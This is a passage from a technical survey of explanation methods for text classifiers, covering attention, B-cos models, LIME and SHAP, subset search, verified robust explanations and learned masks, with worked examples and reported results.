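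On 100 IMDB reviews, SIDU beat LIME and Grad-CAM, an image method that weights activation maps by their gradients. When words were deleted in order of importance, the area under the curve of the class score was 0.154 for SIDU, 0.207 for Grad-CAM and 0.243 for LIME (lower is better). When words were restored in the same order, the areas were 0.551, 0.431 and 0.423 respectively (higher is better). The deletion test may have favoured SIDU because both blank words by setting their vectors to zero. In a harder trial, the classifier predicted the outcome of Danish asylum cases and legal experts judged the highlights. SIDU and Grad-CAM performed about equally well, and neither fully met the experts' expectations.

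BERT has no such filters, so in *Explaining Transformers Through Similarity Difference and Uniqueness Masks*, Parola, Jahromi and colleagues built masks from the similarity between each token's final vector and that of the summary token. One version lowers a similarity threshold step by step, so that each mask keeps more tokens than the last. On film reviews, it gave an average score of 0.735 to words that people had marked as relevant and 0.341 to the rest. A second version, which groups tokens by the angles between their vectors, barely distinguished the two sets of words, with scores of 0.821 and 0.814. SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, gave 0.583 and 0.030, a wider gap than either version. These figures all measure plausibility. Parola and colleagues did not test faithfulness, so it is still unclear whether SIDU's results on convolutional networks extend to transformers.

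### The dispute over attention

Attention remains the easiest score to display, and researchers have argued since 2019 about whether it explains anything. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights are a faithful explanation, two things should follow. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested mainly recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top, which predict from a weighted sum of the token vectors h_i:

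c = Σ_i α_i h_i

Attention agreed only weakly with the other two scores. On IMDB, its average rank correlation was 0.37 with a gradient score (in effect the absolute value of gradient times input) and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation with the gradient score was only about 0.1.

To test the other expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and replaced its attention weights. In a negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the original weights highlighted "waste", and the predicted probability of a positive label was 0.01. They found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so showing either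 as the reason is misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the replacement weights do not come from the model. A network's attention component is trained together with the rest of the network, and substituting other weights breaks the connection between them. To show that attention is arbitrary, one would have to find a single trained model that produces the misleading weights itself, for more than one text. Jain and Wallace also gave no baseline for how much attention normally varies between trained models. People may offer attention as *an* explanation without claiming that it is the only one.

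The objection about the missing model is a good one, but later work largely answered it. Pruthi and colleagues trained such a model, a classifier that relied on "he" and "she" while paying them almost no attention. It shows that attention can be made to mislead deliberately, though not how often it misleads by accident. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) restates the remaining problem in general terms. Explanations based on attention usually imply that the prediction would have been different had the attention been different, but nobody can claim this if sizeable shifts in the weights often leave the prediction unchanged.

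The argument from weak correlations seems less persuasive to us. Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not sufficient to interpret a model, and leave-one-out fails whenever evidence is redundant. Their results also suggest that the correlations are weak because the network mixes information between words. On IMDB, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 in a simple network that processes each word separately before averaging, so that the weight on a position is a weight on a single word. This fits Abnar and Zuidema's finding that attention stops tracking importance once layers have mixed the tokens.

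Chrysostomou and Aletras tried to train this problem away. Their classifiers multiply each term of the weighted sum by an extra score s, which depends only on the word and ignores its context:

c = Σ_i α_i s_i h_i

The simplest version learns one extra number for each word in the vocabulary. Accuracy stayed about the same across five datasets and five types of network. But raw attention benefited little. With one common form of attention, deleting the top word flipped 8.4% of labels before the change and 7.3% after. Attention multiplied by its gradient improved from 11.7% to 14.0% on the same measure, and the share of words that had to be deleted to flip the label fell from 32% to 17%.

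These figures compare different classifiers as well as different explanations. A classifier whose labels flip more easily will make any sensible ranking of words look better. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that, in most cases, their change also improved leave-one-out, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from the new classifier rather than its attention.

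### Building the highlights into the model

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, go further and redesign the network so that its computation yields the attribution directly. For any single text, an ordinary network behaves approximately like a linear function:

f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

Both the weights W and the bias b depend on the text. W(x)x splits neatly into one contribution per token, as in the linear classifier above, but b(x) belongs to no token. A B-cos model removes all bias terms. It also replaces each ordinary product w · x with

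ŵ · x × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1, and cos(x, ŵ) measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. Wang and colleagues mostly use B = 1.5. An input with a cosine of 0.81 then keeps 90% of its response, and one with a cosine of 0.09 keeps 30%. This pushes the weights, during training, to line up with patterns that matter for the task. The token scores add up exactly to the class score.

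Wang and colleagues converted BERT and compared the built-in scores with six methods that explain a trained model, including attention, LIME and gradient times input. The table shows comprehensiveness, averaged over cut-offs from 10% to 90%.

| Dataset | Best other method, ordinary BERT | Best other method, B-cos BERT | Built-in scores, B-cos BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.642 |
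| IMDB | 0.583 | 0.701 | 0.753 |
| HateXplain | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.597 |

The last two columns give the fairer comparison because both use the same classifier. The built-in scores do better on all three datasets, but their margin is only about half as large as in a comparison with ordinary BERT on AG News, and about a third as large on IMDB. The exact sum does not guarantee these results, because W(x) depends on the whole text. Deleting "gorgeous" changes the weights on every other word, so the drop in the score may not equal the contribution of "gorgeous".

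B-cos models also have drawbacks. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on AG News and HateXplain and by 4.2 points on IMDB. Explaining an existing classifier requires retraining it, and the retrained model may behave differently. In HateXplain's test set, 49% of posts containing the word "black" are labelled toxic. Ordinary BERT flagged 53% of these posts as toxic, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 flagged 57%, and one with B = 2.5 flagged 74%. The conversion increased this bias, although the highlights make it easier to spot.

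### From scores to colours

Turning a list of scores into a coloured text takes several decisions, each of which can discard information. One is how to combine scores when the tokeniser splits a rare word. "Unwatchable" might be split into three pieces with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 for the negative label, which have a sum of 0.9, a mean of 0.3 and a maximum of 0.5. If "dull" is a single token with a score of 0.6, "unwatchable" ranks above it by sum, but below it by mean or maximum.

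Gradient methods produce a number for every entry of a word's embedding, so the same choice arises when these numbers are combined into one score. Wang and colleagues add them up, which preserves the sign, and show positive scores in green and negative ones in red. Taking the length of the vector instead makes every score positive. In the linear example, a display with one colour might shade "slow" almost as darkly as "gorgeous" if the software drops the minus sign, or leave it blank if the software cuts off negative scores.

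Scaling hides the overall size of the scores. If the software divides by the largest score in each text, a text with scores of 0.02 and 0.01 looks the same as one with scores of 2 and 1. Thresholds remove some words from the highlights. For instance, the examples in *Contrast-CAT* show only words that score above 0.5. Jahromi and colleagues found that SIDU's threshold, which often makes little difference for images, strongly affected which words were highlighted in a text. Faithfulness tests usually use the scores without this scaling or thresholding, so their results do not necessarily apply to the highlighted text.

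### What readers take from a highlight

Even an accurate visualisation can mislead readers. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English reviews, with each word shaded red at a random intensity. The crowdworkers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shading was meant to show this importance, so nothing else should have influenced the ratings. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to about 7,400 ratings to separate the effect of the colour from other factors.

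Colour had by far the strongest effect on readers' importance ratings, but not the only one. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then declined. Schuff and colleagues suggest that longer words look more important because they cover a larger coloured area. Words in longer sentences and words with weaker sentiment got lower ratings. The sentiment effect suggests that readers confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One participant, unsure why a full stop would be important, rated it 3 despite its red shading. Readers also compared a word's colour with the colours of its neighbours, and one rated "Best" 2 because the other words in the sentence were darker.

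Two further studies tested whether these effects hold in other settings. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in a fact-checking task, and word length and sentence length both had an effect again. In the other, 60 people saw English reviews with real integrated-gradients scores instead of random ones. Word length still had an effect, but sentence length did not.

The last study also tested two remedies. Adjusting the colours to offset the predicted errors stopped the ratings from drifting during the session, but replaced the word-length effect with a different distortion. Bar charts above the words, which give every word the same drawing area, removed the word-length effect. Neither remedy corrected most of the other effects, including the tendency to judge each word relative to the others in its sentence.

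## How can an explanation be found by testing subsets of the words?

Another way to explain a prediction is to run the classifier on altered copies of the text and compare the outputs. This requires only the predicted probabilities, so it works for any classifier, including one available only as an online service. Methods of this kind differ in which copies they test and how they turn the results into an explanation.

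### Removing one word at a time

The simplest such method is leave-one-out, also called occlusion. It needs L + 1 runs of the classifier for a text of L words. In the example review, "gorgeous" and "moving" each score 0.04, and "slow" scores −0.04.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words, single entries of embeddings and units inside the network. For words, they measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. With the sign that their reported scores follow, this is

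importance = log p(x without the word) / log p(x) − 1

On this scale "gorgeous" scores 0.43 and "slow" scores −0.41. The score depends heavily on the classifier's initial confidence. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 is also 0.04, but it scores 4.1.

Negative scores helped Li and colleagues find the causes of errors. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which annotators had labelled strongly positive, "bonehead" scored −0.82. The network was more likely to predict the correct label when the word was removed, apparently because it treated "bonehead" as criticism of the film.

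Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that occlusion is the best possible method on two faithfulness tests. One checks whether deleting the top-ranked word flips the label, and the other correlates the scores with the effects of single deletions. Both tests delete only one word at a time, and occlusion's scores are the effects of those deletions. The tests therefore share occlusion's weakness with redundant evidence. Li and colleagues addressed groups of words by using reinforcement learning to look for the fewest words whose removal changes the label.

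### Fitting a simple model: LIME and SHAP

LIME deletes many different groups of words and summarises the results with a linear model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted an explanation that matches how the classifier behaves near the text in question, even if it would be wrong elsewhere. The default version for text works as follows, according to Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*:

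1. Pick a random number s between 1 and d, the number of distinct words in the text.
2. Pick s distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of them.
3. Run the classifier on the shortened copy.
4. Repeat until there are 5,000 copies.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies with fewer deletions.

The linear model is g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φ_i z_i, where z_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing. LIME chooses the coefficients φ that minimise

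Σ_z π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for copy z, π(z) is its weight, and Ω penalises complicated explanations, for instance by ruling out any with more than K words. The coefficients are the attribution.

Suppose we keep six words of the review fixed and delete "gorgeous", "moving", both or neither. If we weight the four resulting copies equally, the best linear model gives each of these two words a coefficient of 0.25.

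| Words present | Classifier | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.90 | 1.005 |
| "gorgeous" only | 0.86 | 0.755 |
| "moving" only | 0.86 | 0.755 |
| neither | 0.40 | 0.505 |

LIME therefore detects that the two words matter together, which occlusion misses. But no choice of coefficients in its linear model can represent the rule "either word is enough", so the model is off by 0.105 on every copy and predicts a probability above 1 for the full review.

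The weights in LIME's formula matter a good deal. If a copy lacks s of the d distinct words, its weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²)

With the default bandwidth ν = 0.25, a copy of the review that lacks two words has a weight of 0.87, and one that lacks six has a weight of 0.14. With a much smaller ν, only the copies with one deletion would keep much weight, and the coefficient of "gorgeous" would shrink towards 0.04, the word's occlusion score. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose ν. In one of their examples, "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

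The copies are also random, so two runs can give different scores. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores stabilise with enough copies, but the number their proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and, at the default bandwidth, contains a factor of e¹⁶⁰. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the 5,000 copies people use. They also proved that LIME gives large coefficients to the words that matter for linear classifiers and for simple decision trees that look for particular words.

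SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It estimates the Shapley values introduced earlier. For a text with M words, averaging over all orders gives word i the score

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other words, and the first bracket is the share of word orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee show that, among additive explanations, only these scores have all three of these properties: they add up to the prediction, a missing word scores zero, and a word's score never falls if the classifier changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context.

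They also show that LIME's regression gives exactly these scores if Ω is zero and a copy with k of the M words has the weight

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. In an eight-word text, a copy with one word or seven words has a weight of 0.125, and a copy with four words has a weight of about 0.006. SHAP thus gives nearly empty copies as much weight as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME almost ignores them. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, so the linear model has to match the classifier on both. In the example with two words, SHAP also gives each word 0.25. It is exactly right when both words are present or both are missing, but it is off by 0.21 when only one is present.

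LIME and SHAP fall between the two families because what they optimise is the fit between the linear model and the classifier. Neither looks for the rationale with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Consider a classifier with three words:

f = 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × x₃

The Shapley values are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, so a two-word rationale would contain words 1 and 2. This is the best pair for comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers f from 1 to 0.3. Words 1 and 3 are better for sufficiency, because they keep f at 1, while words 1 and 2 keep it at only 0.7.

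### How many subsets are there?

The obvious alternative is to test every subset of the words as a possible rationale and keep the best. Each word is either included or left out, so a text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets.

| Words in the text | All subsets | Subsets with a tenth of the words | Rankings of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 3.6 million |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 million | 3.0 × 10⁶⁴ |
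| 300 | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁴¹ | 3.1 × 10⁶¹⁴ |

At 1,000 runs of the classifier per second, testing every subset of the words takes about a second for a ten-word text and about 36,000 years for a 50-word text. Fixing the size of the rationale shortens the search, so testing every five-word rationale of a 50-word text would take 35 minutes. Even with that limit, an exhaustive search is impractical for a 300-word film review, so practical searches test a small fraction of the subsets and may miss the best one.

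### Beam search

Zhou and Shah ask why, if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, nobody simply searches for the explanation with the best values. They look for the ranking of words that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, with both averaged over every rationale size from 0 to L. The probability for the full text cancels out, which leaves

Δ = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [p(top k words alone) − p(text without the top k words)], for k = 0, …, L

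Each term depends only on the top k words, so a search can build the ranking from the top down and keep a running total. Beam search does this while keeping several candidates in play:

1. Start with an empty ranking.
2. Extend each ranking in the beam with each word that it does not yet contain.
3. Add the new term to the running total of each extended ranking.
4. Keep the B rankings with the highest totals and discard the rest.
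5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the rankings contain every word, then return the best.

Here are the first two rounds for the example review with B = 2 and invented probabilities. (The term for k = 0 is the same for every ranking, so the totals omit it.)

| Round | Ranking so far | p of these words alone | p without them | New term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gorgeous | 0.82 | 0.86 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
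| 1 | moving | 0.80 | 0.86 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 1 | film | 0.56 | 0.89 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 1 | slow | 0.28 | 0.94 | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| 2 | gorgeous, moving | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 2 | moving, gorgeous | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 2 | gorgeous, film | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 2 | moving, film | 0.81 | 0.84 | −0.03 | −0.09 |

In the first round, the other four words score between "film" and "slow", so the search keeps "gorgeous" and "moving". In the second round, it tests 14 extensions and pairs these two words, because removing both lowers the probability to 0.40. The beam now contains the same pair in two orders. All later terms will be the same for both, so the lower-scoring order will always score lower and wastes a place in the beam. Keeping only the best order of each set would avoid this.

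At the end, the words are ranked from L (most important) down to 1. The method then subtracts a constant from every rank so that, as far as possible, words with negative occlusion scores end up below zero. In the example, subtracting 2 would give "gorgeous" 6 and "slow" −1. The results still show only the order of the words, not whether "gorgeous" matters slightly more than "moving" or ten times as much.

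Zhou and Shah tested the search on film-review sentences averaging 19 words. Widening the beam from 1 to 100 raised Δ from 0.697 to 0.720, with most of the gain achieved by a width of 10. It also raised the time per sentence from 0.38 to 4.37 seconds, slightly less than LIME took. A program could find the best ranking of 19 words by running the classifier once on each of the 524,288 subsets, because every term of Δ depends on a set of words and not on their order. Zhou and Shah describe exhaustive search as impossible at this length, but the program would not need to test each of the roughly 10¹⁷ rankings separately. Its results would show how close beam search gets to the optimum on short sentences, though a 30-word sentence would need about a billion runs.

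### Local search

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, fix the size of the rationale first and search for the best set of that size. Let e be a list of zeros and ones, with e_i = 1 if the rationale keeps token i. For a text of d tokens and a permitted share s, the problem is

minimise p(x) − p(x with only the tokens in e), subject to Σ e_i ≤ ⌈s × d⌉

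where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. They solve it separately for shares of 5, 10, 20 and 50% and average the four results. For comprehensiveness, they look for the tokens whose removal lowers the probability most, and they remove the same four shares. Since each size has its own search, the best two-word rationale need not contain the best single word. A ranking, such as the one beam search produces, forces it to.

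Their most successful method, parallel local search, improves a random guess step by step. At 20%, the rationale of an eight-word review has two words. Suppose the search starts with "a" and "film", which give a probability of 0.55 on their own. Each step proposes swapping one word in the rationale for one outside it. Swapping "a" for "gorgeous" raises the probability to 0.84, so the search keeps the change. Swapping "film" for "slow" would lower the probability, so the search rejects it. Swapping "film" for "moving" raises the probability to 0.85, so the search keeps that change too. If a proposed set has already been tested, the search makes more random swaps until it reaches a new one.

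A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a set that no single swap improves, even though a better set exists elsewhere. Hase and colleagues therefore run ten searches from different starting points, with 100 tests each. They gave most of the methods they compared the same budget of 1,000 runs, and local search was the only one that consistently beat testing random subsets. (They also trained some classifiers on partial texts, because they argue that an ordinary classifier's reaction to such texts is partly arbitrary.)

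To see how close local search comes to the optimum, they checked every subset of the 500 shortest test sentences from SST-2, mostly with ten tokens or fewer. Local search matched the best possible sufficiency and came within 0.01 percentage points of the best comprehensiveness. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a ten-token sentence has at most 252 subsets of any one size, so 1,000 tests without repeats can cover all of them. Random search also matched the optimum for sufficiency and came within 0.2 percentage points for comprehensiveness.

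On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose documents average about 300 tokens, local search was still improving when its budget ran out. Its rationales for long texts are therefore probably somewhat worse than the best ones, though nobody can check by how much. For documents of almost 500 tokens, Hase and colleagues needed about 36 seconds per text for one rationale size, twice as long as LIME took.

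### Explanations with a guarantee

The searches above test what happens when the other words are missing. A stronger test requires the label to stay the same for any replacement of the other words within set limits. Anchors (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2018) searches for words that preserve the label in nearly all of a random sample of altered texts, but the sample can miss a change that alters the label. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) instead find words for which they can prove that no change within the limits alters the label.

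Every word w has an embedding x_w, and B(w) is the region around it within which the embedding may change. A set of words E is a robust explanation if the label stays the same whenever the words in E keep their embeddings and all other words move anywhere within their regions. An optimal robust explanation is the cheapest such set:

minimise Σ cost(w) over the words w in E, subject to E being robust

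If every word has the same weight, this is the smallest robust set. The region can be a ball of radius ε around the embedding, or the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the k nearest words. Using the box guarantees that the label stays the same under any replacement by those k words. But the box also contains many points that correspond to no word, so the explanation may be longer than real replacements would require.

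The linear classifier from the discussion of gradients has weights (2, −1) and gives "slow gorgeous film" a score of 0.5. If it predicts "positive" for scores above zero and each entry of an embedding may move by up to 0.1, each free word can lower the score by up to 0.3. With two free words the score can fall to −0.1, but with one it cannot fall below 0.2. Every pair of words is therefore an optimal robust explanation, including "slow" and "film". The guarantee correctly identifies words that are enough to preserve the prediction when held fixed, but some of those words may count against the label. If each entry may move by up to 0.2, freeing even one word can change the prediction, so the only robust explanation is the whole text.

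Both effects occur in practice. La Malfa and colleagues found five equally small explanations for "strange funny twisted brilliant and macabre". All five contained "strange", "twisted" and some of the blank tokens used to pad the input to ten tokens, but only two contained "brilliant". At ε = 0.1, the smallest robust explanation for "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was the entire review.

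To find these explanations, La Malfa and colleagues use a verifier, a program that either proves that no permitted change flips the label or returns a change that does. One of their two algorithms works like this:

1. Keep a list of "conflicts", which is empty at first.
2. Choose the cheapest set E that contains at least one word from every conflict.
3. Ask the verifier whether E is robust. If it is, return E.
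4. If it is not, add the words that the verifier changed to the list as a new conflict, and go back to step 2.

A robust explanation must contain a word from every conflict, because otherwise the change that produced the missed conflict would still flip the label. No robust set can therefore have a lower cost than the E chosen in step 2, so the first E that passes the check is optimal. Small conflicts narrow the choice fastest, so La Malfa and colleagues also search for label-flipping changes that alter few words. Their second algorithm looks for the largest set of words that can vary without flipping the label.

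The main limit is the amount of computation the proofs require. La Malfa and colleagues used networks with at most about 20,000 parameters, five numbers per embedding and texts of up to 100 words. The smaller version of BERT has more than 5,000 times as many parameters and 768 numbers per embedding. Even for these small networks, the faster algorithm's average time rose from 8 seconds at ε = 0.01 to 42 minutes at ε = 0.1.

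Scale is still a major challenge, according to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025). Each robustness check is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all cases in a reasonable time as networks grow. One way to reduce the number of checks is to settle for a minimal explanation, one from which no word can be dropped. The algorithm starts with the whole text, tries to drop each word once, and keeps the word if the check fails. This takes one check per word, but the resulting explanation may not be the smallest possible. Suppose that keeping either "gorgeous" or both "moving" and "film" is enough to guarantee the label. An algorithm that drops "gorgeous" first ends up with "moving" and "film", although "gorgeous" alone would be enough.

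Bassan and colleagues also speed up each check by merging units of the network that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range for each class that is certain to contain the original network's score, so any set of words that is robust for the smaller network is also robust for the original. A set that fails on the smaller network may still be robust for the original, so the algorithm gradually restores units and tries to drop more words.

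For small classifiers, checking for guaranteed robustness can reveal problems that sampling misses. La Malfa and colleagues checked explanations from Anchors that had, on average, preserved the label in at least 97% of sampled texts. For fully connected networks, only 12.5% of these explanations were robust on film reviews and 7.5% on tweets. Anchors does not guarantee this kind of robustness, but La Malfa and colleagues' algorithm can make its explanations robust by adding as few words as possible.

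The method can also look for explanations that leave out certain words, such as names. For the text "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", every robust explanation included "Derrida". Changing only the name's embedding, within the permitted region, could therefore flip the label. This is direct evidence that the classifier relied on a word that should not have mattered.

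## How can an explanation be learned as a mask over the text?

A search over subsets has to run the classifier separately for every set of words it tests. Gradients give more information per run, because one backward pass shows how the output would respond to a small change in each word. To use gradients, a method has to replace the choice between keeping and deleting a word with a mask value between 0 and 1, which it can adjust in small steps.

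### Why a word cannot be half-deleted

A mask value of 0.25 has no meaning for a token, because tokens are entries in a fixed vocabulary and no entry represents a quarter of "gorgeous". Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, consider forcing every mask value to 0 or 1 with a step function, but this makes learning difficult. A small change in the mask usually does not change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

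The solution is to mask the embedding, which is a list of numbers and can change gradually. Berman and colleagues multiply the whole embedding of token i by its mask value m_i. Other methods blend it with the embedding b of a token that carries no information:

x_i′ = m_i x_i + (1 − m_i) b

In the linear classifier used earlier, "gorgeous" has the embedding (1.0, 0.2). With a mask value of 0.25, scaling gives (0.25, 0.05), the same result as blending with a vector of zeros. Blending with b = (0.2, 0.4) gives (0.40, 0.35).

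The output now varies smoothly with the mask, at a rate of

∂f/∂m_i = (x_i − b) · ∂f/∂x_i′

When b is zero and nothing is masked yet, this is gradient times input. The first step of a mask optimisation therefore uses the same information as a gradient highlight, but later steps recompute the gradient on the partly masked text. In the earlier example, "gorgeous" and "moving" each contribute 1 to a score capped at 1, so both gradients are zero on the full text. A penalty on the size of the mask lowers both mask values until they reach 0.5. Any further reduction lowers the score, so the gradient now shows that the words matter.

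Berman and colleagues argue that scaling is safe because a shortened embedding keeps its direction, so scaling down "apple" does not turn it into "orange". However, the classifier may not treat the shortened embedding as a weaker version of the same word. Transformers normalise vectors to a standard size, which may partly undo the scaling. A half-masked embedding is also an out-of-distribution input, as in the soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

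### MaRC: optimising a mask for each text

Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, introduced a method called MaRC, short for "mask-based rationale creation". It blends each word with the padding token, which fills up short texts during training and which the classifier has learned to treat as uninformative. Leaving aside the part that groups neighbouring words, MaRC solves

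minimise −log p(masked text) + log p(complement) + α × (average of m)²

Here p is the probability of the class being explained. The complement replaces each m_i with 1 − m_i, so it gives the classifier what the mask hides. The first term rewards sufficiency, the second rewards comprehensiveness, and the third keeps the mask small.

The table applies this to the example review, using the earlier invented probabilities, masks of only zeros and ones, and α = 1, the value Brinner and Zarrieß used. Lower totals are better.

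| Words kept | p of these words | p of the rest | Total without the complement term | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| gorgeous, moving | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.23 | −0.69 |
| gorgeous, moving, film, but | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.87 |
| all eight | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.41 |

Without the complement term, the best mask selects only "gorgeous", because a mask with one sufficient word has a lower loss than a mask with two. The complement term penalises this choice because the rest of the review still reads as positive. When Brinner and Zarrieß dropped the term, average comprehensiveness on long film reviews fell from 0.518 to 0.304.

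The choice of measure for class evidence also affects which words the mask keeps. With the softmax probability, MaRC favours words that distinguish the class from the others. Suppose a news story about a football club's debts is labelled "business". Words that support both "business" and "sport" do little to raise the probability of "business", so the mask tends to hide them. If MaRC instead applies a sigmoid (a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1) to the "business" score alone, it keeps all the words that support that class.

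#### Making neighbours share a mask value

Brinner and Zarrieß want rationales made of passages, not scattered words. "Good" means something different after "not", and even when no "not" is present, a reader has to see the surrounding words to know this. MaRC therefore computes the mask from two other numbers per word, a weight w_i and a width σ_i:

m_j = sigmoid( Σ_i w_i × exp(−(i − j)² / σ_i) )

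Each word's weight spreads to its neighbours, and σ_i sets how far. If "gorgeous" has w = 3 and σ = 2, it adds 3 to its own sum, 1.82 to the sums of the adjacent words "a" and "moving", and 0.41 to the sums of words two places away. Ignoring the influence of other words, an adjacent word with a weight of −1 then gets a mask value of about 0.69. With σ = 0.2, "gorgeous" adds only 0.02 to the sums of adjacent words, and that neighbour's mask value is 0.27.

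A fourth term in the objective, −β × (average of log σ_i), rewards large widths but still allows a sharp boundary where the other terms favour one. MaRC starts with nearly the whole text visible and learns which words to hide. Its initial values, w = 1.2 and σ = 2 everywhere, give words away from the edges of the text a mask value of about 0.95.

Compactness mainly improves plausibility. Without the fourth term, comprehensiveness rose slightly, from 0.518 to 0.535, and sufficiency worsened slightly, from 0.028 to 0.036. Agreement with the passages that annotators had marked fell much further, from 0.163 to 0.091. A classifier may well rely on scattered words, in which case a preference for passages adds words to the explanation that the classifier did not use. Brinner and Zarrieß also chose their settings by how coherent the explanations looked on validation texts, which again favours plausibility.

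Smoothing is also meant to stop the optimisation from exploiting quirks of the network. Image researchers found that unconstrained optimisation can produce images that look like random noise but get a confident label. Optimising a mask allows less freedom than optimising a whole image, but it could still produce odd blends of words and padding that happen to raise the probability. MaRC therefore also adds random noise to the embeddings and sets a few randomly chosen mask values to 0 or 1 at each step.

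Learning a mask takes hundreds of forward and backward passes, or two to three minutes per text for BERT. The method learns a new mask for each text, so explaining a thousand reviews takes more than a day.

### Training a network to produce masks

The alternative is to train a second network, the explainer, that reads a text and outputs its mask. Barkan, Toib and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Explainability via Attributive Masking Learning*, train one on about 1,000 texts while the classifier stays fixed. The explainer receives the text and the classifier's probabilities, and each token blends with a mask token (or an "unknown" token, for models that have no mask token). Training minimises

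a × mismatch(masked text, original) − b × log(1 − p(complement)) − c × average of log(1 − m_i)

The mismatch is the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities on the masked text and on the original, and it is lowest when the two agree. MaRC instead pushes the label's probability as high as possible. Hiding "slow" raises the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.94, which MaRC rewards and the mismatch term slightly penalises. MaRC therefore searches for words that support the label, whereas Barkan and colleagues search for words that reproduce the prediction.

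Once trained, the explainer needs one forward pass per text. For better results, a user can fine-tune it on the single text being explained, which takes about four more passes per step. The explainer can also be much smaller than the model it explains. Barkan and colleagues used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to explain Llama 2 and Mistral, each with seven billion parameters. The tokenisers differ, so the scores have to be matched to the larger model's tokens. When one RoBERTa token corresponds to several Llama tokens, each Llama token gets a copy of its score. When several RoBERTa tokens correspond to one Llama token, the Llama token gets the highest of their scores.

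Fine-tuning raised comprehensiveness from 0.235 to 0.576 for a RoBERTa classifier on SST-2. The gap suggests that without fine-tuning, the trained explainer often misses what the classifier did with a particular text. For example, if "gorgeous" mattered in most training reviews, the explainer may highlight it in a review where the classifier ignored it.

Part of the gain comes from selection, however. Barkan and colleagues tune a, b and c separately for each dataset and metric. During fine-tuning, they track the metric on the text being explained and keep the mask that scores best. A method's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can therefore belong to different explanations, each chosen for its own test. This is legitimate if the user wants an explanation that is faithful in one of these senses, but the scores are weak evidence that any single explanation is faithful in both.

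The complement term also mattered less here than in MaRC. On short texts labelled with emotions, dropping it lowered comprehensiveness only from 0.71 to 0.67. One likely reason is that short texts contain less redundant evidence. A long film review gives many separate reasons for its verdict, so the smallest set of words sufficient for the prediction omits much of the evidence, whereas in a sentence such as "i was feeling really troubled" it omits little.

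#### When the highlighted part is not enough

Berman and colleagues adapted an explainer for images that outputs a separate mask for each class. They too want the masked text to keep its label, but they train the explainer so that the complement leaves the classifier undecided, with all classes about equally likely. MaRC instead rewards a lower probability for the class, even if the remaining words then read as strong evidence for the opposite label. An undecided classifier seems the better target if the aim is to find all the evidence for a label without deliberately leaving the counter-evidence behind. Two further terms keep the visible share of the text between a minimum and a maximum and penalise differences between neighbouring mask values.

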